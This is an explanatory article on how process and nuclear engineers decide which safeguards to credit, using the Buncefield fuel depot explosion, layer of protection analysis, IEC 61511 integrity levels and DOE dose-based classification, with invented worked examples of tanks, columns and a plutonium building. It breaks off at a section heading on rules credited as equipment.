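# Credited safety controls and independent protection layers, from engineered plant to software and AI

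## What it means to take credit for a safety control

A plant that handles petrol or plutonium contains many things that might stop an accident, including valves, alarms, walls and written limits. The plant's safety analysis relies on some of these, and without any one of them it would no longer show that the plant is safe. Engineers say that the analysis "takes credit" for them, and call them credited controls. The rest is ordinary equipment, which may well help to stop an accident, but the analysis does not depend on it. The distinction developed in chemical and nuclear engineering, but it has counterparts in software and bears on the safeguards that companies now place around AI models.

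### A tank that can overflow

In one example, a pipeline fills a storage tank with petrol. The petrol is the hazard, meaning a stock of material or energy that can do harm. A level controller reads a gauge and closes the inlet valve as the tank fills. If the level climbs too far, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator has to shut the valve. A separate switch higher up, called a high-level trip, shuts off the flow automatically. A containment wall (a "bund" in British usage) surrounds the tank to hold any spill.

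An accident at the tank is a sequence of events. The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees nuclear plants that contractors run for it, and its standard for their safety analyses calls the first event the initiating event (DOE, 2014). Here it could be a gauge that sticks. The controller keeps the valve open because the reading has stopped rising, the level passes the alarm point and then the trip point, petrol runs over the rim, and a spark ignites the vapour. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines a "safeguard" as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain after the initiating event or mitigates the consequences. This covers the alarm, the trip and the wall.

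Each safeguard has a safety function, the specific action or property that prevents or limits the harm. The trip's function is to stop the inflow before the liquid reaches the rim. Naming the device is not enough to specify this function, because a working high-level switch might ring a bell at the right height without closing a valve to stop the inflow.

A real tank failed in much the same way in December 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The details come from *Buncefield*, a 2011 account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major-hazard sites. Tank 912, which could hold six million litres, was filling with petrol from a pipeline overnight while supervisors watched the level on a screen. At 3.05 a.m. the reading stopped rising, though the tank kept filling. Three alarms relied on that gauge, and none sounded because the reading never reached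 their set points. A separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves also failed. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and over 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after six. Nobody died, but more than 40 people were hurt, and the fire burned for five days. The containment walls also leaked, and fuel and firefighting liquids got into the groundwater.

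### Engineered and administrative controls

An engineered control is a physical or automatic feature that works without anybody following a rule. The containment wall is passive because it works just by being there. The trip is active because it has to sense the level, send a signal and move a valve, usually with external power. An administrative control is a rule, limit or procedure that people must follow, such as an instruction never to fill the tank more than nine-tenths full.

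The alarm's bell is electrical hardware, but the petrol keeps flowing until an operator hears the bell, believes it and acts. For the purpose of stopping the flow, the alarm is therefore an administrative control.

Engineers also distinguish between preventive and mitigative controls. Preventive controls, such as the trip, stop the release or make it less likely, while mitigative controls, such as the wall, limit the damage after it happens.

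When engineers can choose between controls, they follow a hierarchy. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board set out the Department of Energy's (DOE) version in its comments on a rule that DOE proposed in 2018. Removing the hazardous material or keeping less of it comes first. After that, engineered controls rank above administrative ones, passive above active, and preventive above mitigative. The hierarchy also favors controls that are close to the hazard and controls that work against several hazards at once. A DOE standard that Integrated Publishing reproduces online explains that controls relying on people's compliance rank lower because of the "inherent uncertainty of human performance".

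These preferences can conflict. The trip is preventive but active, while the wall is passive but only mitigates, and the hierarchy gives no formula for choosing between them. DOE calls the selection a matter of judgement. If a plant needs a credited control and chooses a rule over available equipment, DOE wants the technical reasons in writing.

The switch on Tank 912 is an example of an engineered control that depended on people following a rule. It had a lever for testing. Raising the lever made the circuit respond as if the tank were full, and letting it hang below the horizontal disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever level between tests. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the installers seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device, and they left it off. The automatic shutdown therefore depended on someone refitting a padlock after every test and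 knowing why it mattered. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. This moved the protection up the hierarchy of controls, because it no longer relied on someone remembering the padlock.

### Defence in depth

No single control is reliable enough to protect a plant on its own, however high it ranks. Defence in depth means placing several layers between the hazard and the people it could hurt, so that if one layer fails, another remains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels for nuclear power plants, which roughly apply to the tank. The controller keeps operation normal. The alarm detects a departure from normal. The trip stops that departure from becoming a spill, the wall contains a spill, and evacuation and the fire service deal with whatever gets past the wall.

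All of this works only if the layers fail separately, and the IAEA treats their independent effectiveness as a necessary part of the idea. If the alarm reads the same gauge as the controller, a stuck gauge both starts the accident and keeps the alarm from sounding. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail from one shared cause, and AIChE notes that it can involve the initiating event as well as the safeguards. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield relied on the same gauge, so they were one layer. Chemical engineers reserve the term independent protection layer for a safeguard that can stop the sequence regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* lists seven attributes that such a safeguard must have.

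Layers can also weaken each other through the people who work with them. The gauge on Tank 912 was unreliable and the high-level switch was often inoperable, so each weakness left the site more dependent on the other device. The COMAH Competent Authority found that management never looked at the two weaknesses together.

### What credit adds

Credit is part of the safety argument about a plant, whereas defence in depth describes the plant itself. Analysts begin with an unmitigated analysis, which estimates the harm assuming no control works. For the tank, that means an overflow, a vapour cloud and an explosion at full strength. If the result is unacceptable, they include a control in the analysis, estimate the remaining harm, and repeat until the result is tolerable. DOE describes taking credit for mitigative features "incrementally" in this way. The credited controls are those the analysts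 had to include to reach a tolerable result.

In its answers to questions about the standard, DOE (2026) gives the example of a credited air filter that is 99.9 per cent efficient and so cuts the consequences of a release to a thousandth. Suppose that an accident would give a neighbour a dose of 50 units with no filter, and the limit is 25. Taking credit for the filter lowers the estimated dose to 0.05. Without that credit, the estimate stays at 50 and the plant fails to meet the limit, even though the filter is installed.

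Credit is therefore a poor guide to which safeguard prevents the most accidents. The tank's alarm goes off before its trip, so over the years an attentive operator may well prevent more overflows than the trip does. The analysts can still leave the alarm uncredited if the trip and the wall are enough to support the safety argument.

A rule can also be credited as a safety control. DOE calls a rule a "specific administrative control" when it performs a safety function that would require credited equipment if equipment performed it instead. These rules have stricter requirements for implementation and verification, according to another DOE standard in the Integrated Publishing collection.

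### The duties that follow

When the owner of the tank credits the trip, the owner takes on duties for it. DOE spells out these duties more fully than most regulators do, in *Appendix A to Subpart B to Part 830*, a policy statement attached to its nuclear safety rule. The British regulators use the term "safety critical" equipment instead of credited controls, but nearly every duty corresponds to something that went wrong at Buncefield.

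The process starts with design. The owner writes down the safety function, the parts that serve it, what those parts must do, and the measurable performance that would prove they do it. For the trip, the measure might be that a valve shuts within a set number of seconds of the liquid reaching a stated height. The equipment must meet design standards suited to its role. DOE applies the same requirement to supporting equipment, so the owner must either put the trip's power supply in the same class or guarantee the function some other way. Quality assurance covers the purchase, the installation and the records. At Buncefield, the contractor ordered a switch without establishing what the site required of it, and the supplier never asked what the switch was for.

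Credited controls must also be tested periodically. Under DOE's policy, operators must treat equipment that fails a required test as inoperable until someone shows otherwise. Operating limits specify what operators must do in the meantime, which is normally to repair the equipment within a fixed time and take some further step if they can't. For the tank, that step could be to stop filling it. Buncefield had no such rules in force. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the earlier switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank without a working switch until a replacement arrived on 1 July. A neighbouring petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a switch.

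Changes need review, and approval from the regulator if they could undermine the safety analysis. The COMAH Competent Authority records that Buncefield's safety report called for a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the new switch was installed without its padlock. Owners must also report failures and breaches of the limits. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the explosion. Supervisors often freed it themselves by raising it and letting it settle. The defect log did not show the pattern, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

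### What ordinary equipment is spared

DOE divides its credited equipment into two grades, safety class and safety significant, and puts everything else under "other hazard controls". It expects these other controls to meet the usual industry codes for their type, but does not ask for a documented evaluation showing that they are adequate. General maintenance programmes cover them. DOE says that proposed changes involving these controls still go through change review, because uncredited controls also contribute to defence in depth.

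One obvious reason not to credit every control is cost. Each credited control requires tests, records and trained people, and a plant may have to stop when one is out of service.

A better reason to credit only some controls is to focus attention on them. DOE (2015) tells analysts not to spend effort on common industrial hazards that national codes already govern. DOE's *Safety-significant structures, systems, and components* (1994) explains the safety-significant grade as a way to ensure that important equipment gets "adequate attention", but the grade means little if it covers the whole plant. The Buncefield site had a list of critical parts, as its own manual required, but staff had drawn it up without any real rationale, and it was no use for deciding what to maintain.

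The third drawback is spurious trips. An automatic trip can shut a valve when nothing is wrong. If a plant has ten trips and each fires falsely once in five years, the plant stops for no reason twice a year on average. Each stop loses money, and the restart disturbs the process again. An owner who credits more functions will tend to install more automatic devices, and will have to act whenever one is down, though the credit label does not cause spurious trips by itself. Staff also feel pressure not to stop. At Buncefield, they gave priority to two of the three incoming pipelines because they feared a financial penalty if either slowed or stopped.

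These are fair reasons to keep the credited group small. But crediting fewer controls also means less work for the owner, so a reviewer should ask to see why the owner did or did not credit each control.

### Whether it exists, whether it works, whether the argument relies on it

People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The supervisors' screens at Buncefield showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves. Some supervisors assumed it worked, but nobody had ever connected it.

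The high-level switch existed, but the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports in its Loss Prevention Bulletin that operating staff disputed whether it worked, even though the new switch had passed maintenance tests. Both could be right because of the switch's lever. The circuit responds when a tester raises the lever, but once the tester lets go, a lever without a padlock can fall to the position that disables the switch. The test was therefore good evidence that the circuit worked, but gave no evidence that the switch would work in the next overfill. Site audits covered even less, since the COMAH Competent Authority found that they checked whether a system was in place, but not how good it was or whether anyone used it.

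One has to read the safety analysis to find out whether the safety argument relies on a control, because inspecting or testing the control cannot show this. The site's safety report relied on its containment walls and claimed that they complied with industry codes, but three of the walls had joints that were neither watertight nor fire resistant, and staff had seen some of the joints leak.

People can also depend on a control that has not been credited. Supervisors who had lost confidence in the level system brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when a tank was nearly full. The clock presumably worked, and on some nights people depended on it, but nobody had a duty to check its battery and no safety analyst would have credited it.

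## How process plants decide which protection layers count

Chemical companies usually decide which safeguards to credit with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a short calculation done for one accident at a time. AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) developed it in the 1990s with Dow and several other companies. According to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), some of the companies wanted to screen accidents so that fewer needed a full risk study. Others wanted to work out how reliable their automatic trips had to be.

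### One accident, step by step

A distillation column is a tall heated vessel that separates liquids by boiling. A pressure sensor, a controller and a valve form a control loop that holds the pressure steady. If the loop fails and the valve drifts shut, the pressure climbs until the column bursts. A relief valve can vent the column, and an alarm can prompt an operator to cut the heat. The owner wants to know whether the column also needs an automatic trip on the heater's fuel supply, and how reliable that trip must be.

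The analyst starts by fixing one sequence, with one initiating event (the loop fails) and one outcome (the column bursts and kills somebody). The next step is to estimate how often the sequence starts. A common figure for a control loop is one failure in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Then the analyst lists every safeguard that anyone on the team can name, which here might include the relief valve, the alarm, operator training, regular maintenance and the site fire brigade. Most of the list doesn't survive the next step, which strikes out any safeguard that fails a set of tests. The analyst multiplies the failure probabilities of the survivors and compares the result with a target:

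accident frequency = F × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

F is the number of times a year that the initiating event happens, and each P is one surviving safeguard's probability of failure on demand. If the result is too high, the same numbers give the probability of failure that one further safeguard must achieve:

required P = target ÷ (F × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)

Suppose the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, the alarm and its operator fail on one in ten, and the company will tolerate 0.00001 bursts a year, or one in 100,000 years. The existing safeguards give 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 bursts a year, which is ten times the tolerable rate. The trip must therefore fail on no more than one demand in ten.

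Someone in the company has to choose the target accident frequency, because the method does not supply it. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, call this choice politically sensitive. In *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from the consultancy Kenexis, the target is 0.00001 a year for an accident that kills one person and a tenth of that for one that kills several.

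Analysts can also multiply by the probabilities of the accident's circumstances, such as the chance that escaping vapour will ignite or that somebody will be nearby. They call these probabilities conditional modifiers. A modifier of 0.1 lowers the calculated risk as much as a working alarm does, but it involves no equipment that anybody has to install or test.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels based on its required probability of failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the standard's 2003 edition.

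| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.01, below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | at least 0.001, below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | at least 0.0001, below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | at least 0.00001, below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. These bands apply to functions that are needed only rarely, such as a trip or an airbag. For functions in constant use, such as a car's steering, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

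The column's trip, at exactly 0.1, is at the upper limit of level 1. The training slides count any level 1 trip as 0.1 and any level 2 trip as 0.01, the worst value in each band, so their method would require level 1 here. An owner who orders "a level 1 trip" without specifying the number could receive a trip rated anywhere from 0.1 to 0.01.

High levels are rare. Foord and colleagues report that on a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 of 300 functions needed no level, 18 needed level 1 and one needed level 2. If an analysis calls for level 4, under the 2003 edition, designers should consider changing the process or adding layers before relying so heavily on one trip.

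A trip's probability of failure depends on how often the owner tests it as well as on its parts, because a fault in idle equipment stays hidden until a test or an accident reveals it. For a simple device, the probability is roughly the interval between tests divided by twice the average time to failure. A trip that fails once in 50 years on average has a probability of failure of 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.1 with tests every ten years. An owner who lets the tests lapse therefore loses most of the credit, even if the equipment is the same.

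### What a safeguard must show

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 is valid only if the failure of one safeguard doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. The tests are largely meant to ensure this. According to the training slides, a safeguard should be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. AIChE's longer list of seven attributes, which Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains, adds control over access and changes.

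A specific safeguard is one designed to stop the accident being analysed. One British fuel terminal multiplied its estimate of the accident's frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which made the accident look ten times rarer. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advised removing both figures. Training doesn't itself close a valve, and its benefit should already be included in the operators' error rate.

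Primatech treats independence as the key test: a safeguard must be independent of the initiating event and of the other credited safeguards. An operator whose mistake starts the sequence cannot be credited with catching it, and a pump that runs on mains power does not protect against a power cut. If two safeguards depend on each other, the analyst may credit only one, and the cautious choice is the one more likely to fail.

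To be dependable, a safeguard must cut the risk at least tenfold and act in time. The same terminal credited a manual emergency shutdown that it expected to fail on four demands in ten, well short of a tenfold reduction. In a compressor study that Foord and colleagues describe, the team gave the operators no credit because gas pressure would have risen too fast for anybody to respond. The training slides call for about 20 minutes between an alarm and the danger.

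A safeguard must also be auditable, meaning that somebody can check that it works. The unconnected stop button at Buncefield did not meet this requirement. The maintenance contractor never tested it, according to the COMAH Competent Authority, and a single test would have shown that it was not connected.

Access control also failed at Buncefield. The tank gauging system had built-in security, but its settings let everyone in the control room change any parameter, including the levels at which the alarms sounded. The investigators found no sign that this affected events on the night of the accident. Still, an analyst can't assign a failure probability to an alarm if anyone on shift can change its set point.

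Change control means reviewing and approving a modification before making it. The manufacturer of the Buncefield high-level switch had changed the design in a way that made the padlock on its test lever essential. The investigators found that a rigorous review could have revealed the flaw early. The manufacturer also did not tell installers or users that the padlock was now essential.

A safeguard must pass these tests separately for each sequence, so the same device may count in one and not in another. In the column example, the alarm might share the control loop's pressure sensor. If the sequence starts because that sensor wrongly reports normal pressure, the controller does the wrong thing and the alarm stays silent. The alarm then gets no credit, so the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year, and the trip needs a probability of failure of 0.01 instead of 0.1. If a blocked outlet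 starts the sequence instead, the sensor still works and the alarm keeps its credit.

The training slides include an example of a column with the same figures but no alarm credit. The proposed trip has three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger it, and two fuel valves, either of which can stop the heat. Without the alarm credit, an owner may therefore have to buy several instruments and an extra valve, which gives analysts a reason to look for ways to keep the credit.

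### How far the ordinary control system counts

Even with its own sensor, the column's alarm would normally sound through the plant's ordinary control system, the computers that keep the process running. Owners usually don't build this system to the safety standard, IEC 61511, but clauses 9.3 and 9.4 of the standard let analysts credit it within limits. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, read through most of the current wording in a podcast recorded by the consultancy Kenexis in January 2025.

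Clause 9.3.2 caps the risk reduction from a protection layer in the control system at 10, which means a probability of failure no lower than 0.1. The 2003 edition set the limit at "below 10" and let owners claim more only if they built the control system to the safety standard. The standard also limits what analysts may assume when the control system is the cause of the hazard. Under clause 8.2.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, they may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. The familiar figure of 0.1 failures a year for a control loop is therefore close to the lowest the standard permits, and a poorly maintained loop could fail much more often.

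Clause 9.3.4 limits how many functions of the control system can appear in one sequence. If the control system started the accident, the analyst may credit one of its protective functions. If something else started it, the analyst may credit two. Marszal's example in the Kenexis podcast is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. When the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system might cause this by mishandling the flow. It might also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot and turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops. The standard allows only two of these three roles in one accident, so if the control system caused the loss of flow, the analyst may credit either the alarm or the flame reduction, but not both.

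If a pump failure cut the flow, both the alarm and the flame reduction could count. If the control loop failed, only one could, probably the alarm, because the flame reduction tends to use the same flow sensor as the loop.

In the distillation column, the failed loop and the alarm already take both places in the control system, so the trip must be outside it. This is true even in the first version of the example, where the trip only has to reduce risk by a factor of 10.

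Clause 9.3.5 adds that the functions must be separate enough from the initiating event, and from each other, to deliver the risk reduction claimed for them. The standard leaves "enough" to judgement, though its notes list things to examine, from input modules and relays to bypass tools. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions may share the central processor and nothing else. His fault-tree calculations suggest that such a pair can reach a combined risk reduction of 100 but not 1,000. Many control systems have a hot backup, a second controller that takes over when the first one fails. According to the notes, this backup does not count as independent, although people often argue that it does. It shares parts and firmware with the first controller and takes over only if the system detects the failure.

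Clause 9.4 also requires the owner to assess whether the protection layers could fail together or along with the control system. The assessment must cover the layers' independence, diversity and physical separation. Two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe can still clog in the same week if the fluid is dirty, and the same fluid could block a relief valve.

### A separate switch that could not act

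The high-level switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield would have done well on the independence test because it did not rely on the gauge that stuck. But its test lever was down, which disabled the switch and made its probability of failure 1.

As the tank filled, a lid floating on the petrol would lift a hanging weight, the weight would raise a magnet, and the magnet would trip the circuit. The lever could drop to a position that disabled the switch because the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and testers pushed the lever down to test those switches. That position had no use on Tank 912, and the COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the risk was unnecessary.

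The testing formula assumes that a test leaves the equipment in working order. At Buncefield, a test could disable the switch, so testing more often would not have helped.

A standard analysis would also have underestimated how often the gauge failed by a factor of several hundred. Analysts usually assume that a control loop fails 0.1 times a year, but the gauge stuck 14 times in about 100 days, or roughly 50 times a year. Most of the 14 failures were harmless, because a stuck gauge threatens an overflow only when the tank is nearly full and still filling.

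The supervisors had little chance of catching the error. The display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and the supervisors did not know. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm if a tank's level reading did not change while fuel was flowing in, but the site had not upgraded. One supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

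The investigators traced these faults to management. A contractor wrote the site's safety report, and the operating company's board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised it. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The firm that had installed the switch without its padlock was fined £1,000.

In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, an official board of inquiry then said similar sites should fit an automatic overfill prevention system physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A joint task group of industry and regulators proposed LOPA as the common way to decide how reliable each system should be. Sites had until June 2007 to finish. The regulator sampled the results and found fundamental errors, according to a briefing by the pipeline operators' association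 UKOPA (2008).

### Rough numbers and generous credit

One objection to the method is that its inputs are crude. *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the CCPS handbook on LOPA, reports that published failure probabilities for relief valves run from 0.1 to 0.00001, and uses 0.01 for screening. In the column example without the alarm, if the relief valve's failure probability were 0.1, the trip's would have to be 0.001. If the valve's were 0.00001, the column would beat its target tenfold with no trip. The value chosen from the published range can therefore decide whether the owner buys a trip.

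Defenders answer that LOPA was always a simplified method, and that analysts can use a fuller one for difficult cases. The fuller methods also have trouble with data. Foord and colleagues warn that the precision of a quantitative risk assessment "may be an illusion", particularly when it deals with human behaviour. They prefer to screen large numbers of functions with a quicker tool and save LOPA for the important ones. This is a fair defence of rough numbers if the analyst picks cautious ones and checks how much the result changes when they vary.

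Another weakness is the rule of taking one initiating event at a time, because a tank can overflow for several reasons and each may look tolerable alone. Chambers works through the example of a petrol tank that a ship fills 50 times a year. The operators might connect the wrong tank or misjudge the free space, or the ship might send too much. Each of these mistakes has a one in 200 chance per filling, so each has a frequency of 0.25 a year. The gauge might also stick, or the inlet valve might jam open. The tank has a gauge alarm, a second operator who checks the level, and a trip not built to the safety standard, each with a failure probability of 0.1. The alarm gets no credit when the gauge or the valve is the cause.

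Chambers sets a target of one explosion in ten million years. The worst of the five causes, considered alone, requires an extra trip with a failure probability of 0.017, which is level 1. All five together require 0.0046, which is level 2. An owner who considers only the worst cause may therefore buy a trip with too low a level and document it as sufficient. The remedy is to add up every credible cause before comparing the total with the target, as British guidance has recommended since 2009. An annex to the current standard has a worksheet for this.

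Chambers and colleagues examined 15 studies in which companies had applied the method to tank overfill, all sent to HSE after Buncefield. The estimated frequency of initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 a year to nearly 12 a year. Some of that spread must be real, since sites handle different fuels and fill their tanks at different rates, but those differences can't easily explain a factor of 50,000. At the low end, a kerosene and ethanol terminal used such optimistic figures that it would have met its own target of one in a million with no protection layers.

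Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor appeared to serve more than one layer. Several gave ordinary alarms or trips a failure probability below 0.1, which the standard forbids. Some counted low staffing two or three times, as a reason nobody would be near the explosion and again as a reason nobody would die in it. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one number.

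The reviewers blamed poor data and poor training, and did not conclude that the method was useless. They noted that the consultants behind most of the studies had recommended high-integrity overfill protection anyway. Eleven of the 15 studies called for a new or upgraded automatic system. Confusion over the tests extends beyond Britain. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), an AIChE conference paper, reports frequent misunderstanding among analysts, installers and plant operators over more than 15 years of practice.

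Industry and regulators responded in December 2009 with detailed guidance on LOPA for tank overflow, published as an appendix to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. HSE then asked the companies for fresh studies. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of Layer of Protection Analysis* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports many of the same problems in them. Some companies claimed that an operator would make a mistake only once in a thousand attempts, which HSE's specialists considered a very low rate to claim without strong evidence. Others took ignition probabilities from blowouts on offshore platforms and applied them to clouds of petrol vapour on land. Some split the control system into a sensor, a processor and a valve, and claimed a failure rate for each that was lower than the lowest rate allowed for the whole system. No study listed a human-factors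 specialist on its team.

Guidance had evidently not been enough, perhaps partly because a finished LOPA doesn't show where its numbers came from. One engineer told the reviewers that his company had its error probabilities on record, but he didn't know their source and remembered only that the company had always used them.

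## How nuclear facilities classify equipment by the harm it prevents

DOE's method for nuclear facilities starts with how badly an accident would hurt people if nothing stopped it. The severity of that harm determines whether a facility needs credited controls and which grade they belong to. Layer of protection analysis starts instead with how often an accident begins, so a fire expected once in 100,000 years might meet a chemical company's target with no safeguards. A DOE facility needs the top grade of protection against the same fire if it could give a neighbour a high enough dose of radiation.

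The steps come from the Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), a standard for facilities that handle nuclear material but are not reactors, such as plutonium workshops and waste stores.

### Doses and the people who receive them

The standard measures doses in rem, a US unit that weights the radiation energy a body absorbs by the damage that type of radiation does. One rem is a hundredth of a sievert, the international unit. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources, and US rules normally allow a nuclear worker up to 5 rem a year. In accident calculations, DOE counts the dose that builds up over the following 50 years, because inhaled plutonium stays in the body and keeps irradiating it.

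Analysts consider how an accident could harm the public, workers elsewhere on the site, and workers inside the facility. For the public, they estimate the dose to an imaginary adult who stands wherever it would be highest, usually on the site boundary. DOE's guideline for this person is 25 rem, and an accident that would exceed it requires safety class controls. For workers elsewhere on the site, they estimate the dose to someone 100 metres from the release, and the threshold for safety significant controls is 100 rem. DOE sets no figure for workers inside the facility, because their dose depends too much on where they stand. The owner must provide safety significant controls for them if an accident could kill or seriously injure one of them or cause a significant exposure.

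Safety class covers only radiation hazards. Controls against a toxic gas that could poison the site's neighbours would be safety significant, even though they protect the public.

### Calculating the dose

Analysts list the largest quantity of each hazardous material the facility may hold and the events that could release it. They may exclude an aircraft crash or other man-made external event if a cautious estimate puts its likelihood below one in a million a year, but DOE allows no such cut-off for accidents that start inside the facility. They can exclude one of those only by showing that it is physically impossible, or that it would take many unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to make and that have never occurred together at any such facility. A claim of physical impossibility cannot rely on the facility's own safety features.

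As an example, take an invented building where technicians process plutonium powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. The building may hold 10 kilograms of powder, and the accident is a fire. DOE's standard gives the amount released as a product of five factors:

release = M × D × A × R × L

M is the stock of material that the fire could reach, and D is the fraction of that material the fire affects. A is the fraction of the affected material that becomes airborne, R is the fraction of the airborne material fine enough to inhale, and L is the fraction that escapes from the building. In the unmitigated analysis, L is always 1, and D is 1 unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. Suppose a hundredth of the powder becomes airborne and four-tenths of that is fine enough to inhale. The release is then 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 1 = 40 grams.

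The dose depends on how much of this a person inhales:

dose = release × W × B × C

W measures how concentrated the plume is when it reaches the person, B is the breathing rate, and C is the dose from each gram inhaled. DOE sets B at 0.00033 cubic metres a second and gives a standard W of 0.0035 for the worker at 100 metres. Suppose W is 0.0005 at the site boundary and each microgram inhaled gives 10 rem. The neighbour inhales 6.6 micrograms and receives 66 rem. The worker inhales about 46 micrograms and receives 462 rem. Both doses are over their thresholds, so the building needs credited controls.

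### Why the analysis assumes that nothing works

Suppose the building has ventilation filters that would let only a hundredth of the powder through in a fire. An analyst who assumed from the start that the filters work would calculate a dose of 0.66 rem for the neighbour and conclude that the building needs no safety class equipment. The filters would then be treated as ordinary equipment, without the testing and other duties required of credited equipment, even though the dose is that low only if they work.

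Removing one control at a time does not solve the problem. Suppose the building also has a fireproof safe, where technicians keep all but one kilogram of the powder. The invented doses are then as follows.

| Controls that work | Neighbour's dose (rem) | Dose to worker at 100 metres (rem) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 462 |
| Safe only | 6.6 | 46 |
| Filters only | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| Safe and filters | 0.07 | 0.5 |

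An analyst calculates a dose of 6.6 rem after removing only the filters, 0.66 rem after removing only the safe, and 66 rem after removing both. Each control looks dispensable while the other is working.

DOE therefore excludes filters, active equipment such as sprinklers, actions by operators and nearly all rules from the unmitigated analysis. Some assumptions have to stay, because an accident needs a physical setting. Analysts may count passive equipment that the accident would not damage, or that they can show would survive it, and the safe might qualify. But if such an item prevents significant harm, the owner must classify it as safety class or safety significant, so the same requirements apply whether or not the analysis counts it. The 10-kilogram limit is a rule, but it may also stay if the owner credits it, because the calculation needs some limit on the stock to give M a value.

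In practice, analysts have counted other controls that should have been left out. As chair of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, Connery (2024) sent the Secretary of Energy a staff report that describes several cases. In April 2018, methane built up in four waste drums at Idaho National Laboratory and blew off their lids, though no workers were in the building. A safety analysis there had assumed that, if gas in a drum ignited, a worker 100 metres away would leave within 15 minutes. The analysis for the plutonium facility at Los Alamos assumed that limits on combustible material would keep a fire within two lines of gloveboxes or one laboratory room. The 2014 standard allows neither assumption at this stage.

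Both sites were still using DOE's 1994 guide, which DOE's *DOE-STD-3009-94 Chg Notice 3* (2026) lists as superseded. DOE requires existing facilities to use the 2014 method only in limited circumstances. Otherwise, it had just encouraged them to switch within five to ten years. The board's staff surveyed about 60 existing defence facilities with continuing missions and found that four had approved analyses under the newer standard.

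### Choosing and grading the controls

If the neighbour's unmitigated dose is above the 25 rem guideline, the owner must provide safety class controls that prevent the accident or bring the dose below the guideline. Every control that could interrupt the accident is a candidate, but the owner does not have to credit them all.

In the invented building, either the safe or the filters would be enough, and a reviewer could reasonably accept either choice. The filters reduce the dose more, but they need fans and electricity. The safe is passive, but it protects only the powder that technicians have put back in it.

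Suppose the owner chooses the safe and grades it safety class. It reduces the neighbour's dose to 6.6 rem and the worker's to 46 rem. Both are below their thresholds, so the filters are no longer needed to meet them. The filters may still have to be safety significant, because DOE requires that grade for any control that makes a major contribution to defence in depth. The standard gives filtered ventilation that backs up a safety class control as an example. DOE also wants these backup controls to be independent of each other and of the controls they support. A qualitative argument is enough to show independence, so a DOE control can be credited without the failure probability that a chemical plant would have to assign to it.

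If the neighbour's unmitigated dose falls between 5 and 25 rem, DOE expects the owner to consider safety class controls and to explain in writing why it did or did not choose them. The invented building would fall in this range if it held only two kilograms of powder, which would give a dose of about 13 rem. The standard uses "should" here, which marks a recommended practice, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The owner therefore has more freedom than it would at 26 rem, but a reviewer can examine its written reasons.

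The Department of Energy (DOE) uses the 25 rem guideline to select controls and does not treat it as an absolute limit on the dose that remains after them. If an existing facility has no workable way to get below 25 rem, DOE requires the owner to identify the accidents concerned, give the reasons for rejecting other controls, describe any planned improvements and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The owner must update this analysis every year until the dose falls below 25 rem. In 2010 the safety board used the approval of such an analysis at Los Alamos, under the 1994 guide, to argue for clearer requirements.

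### Rules credited as if they were equipment

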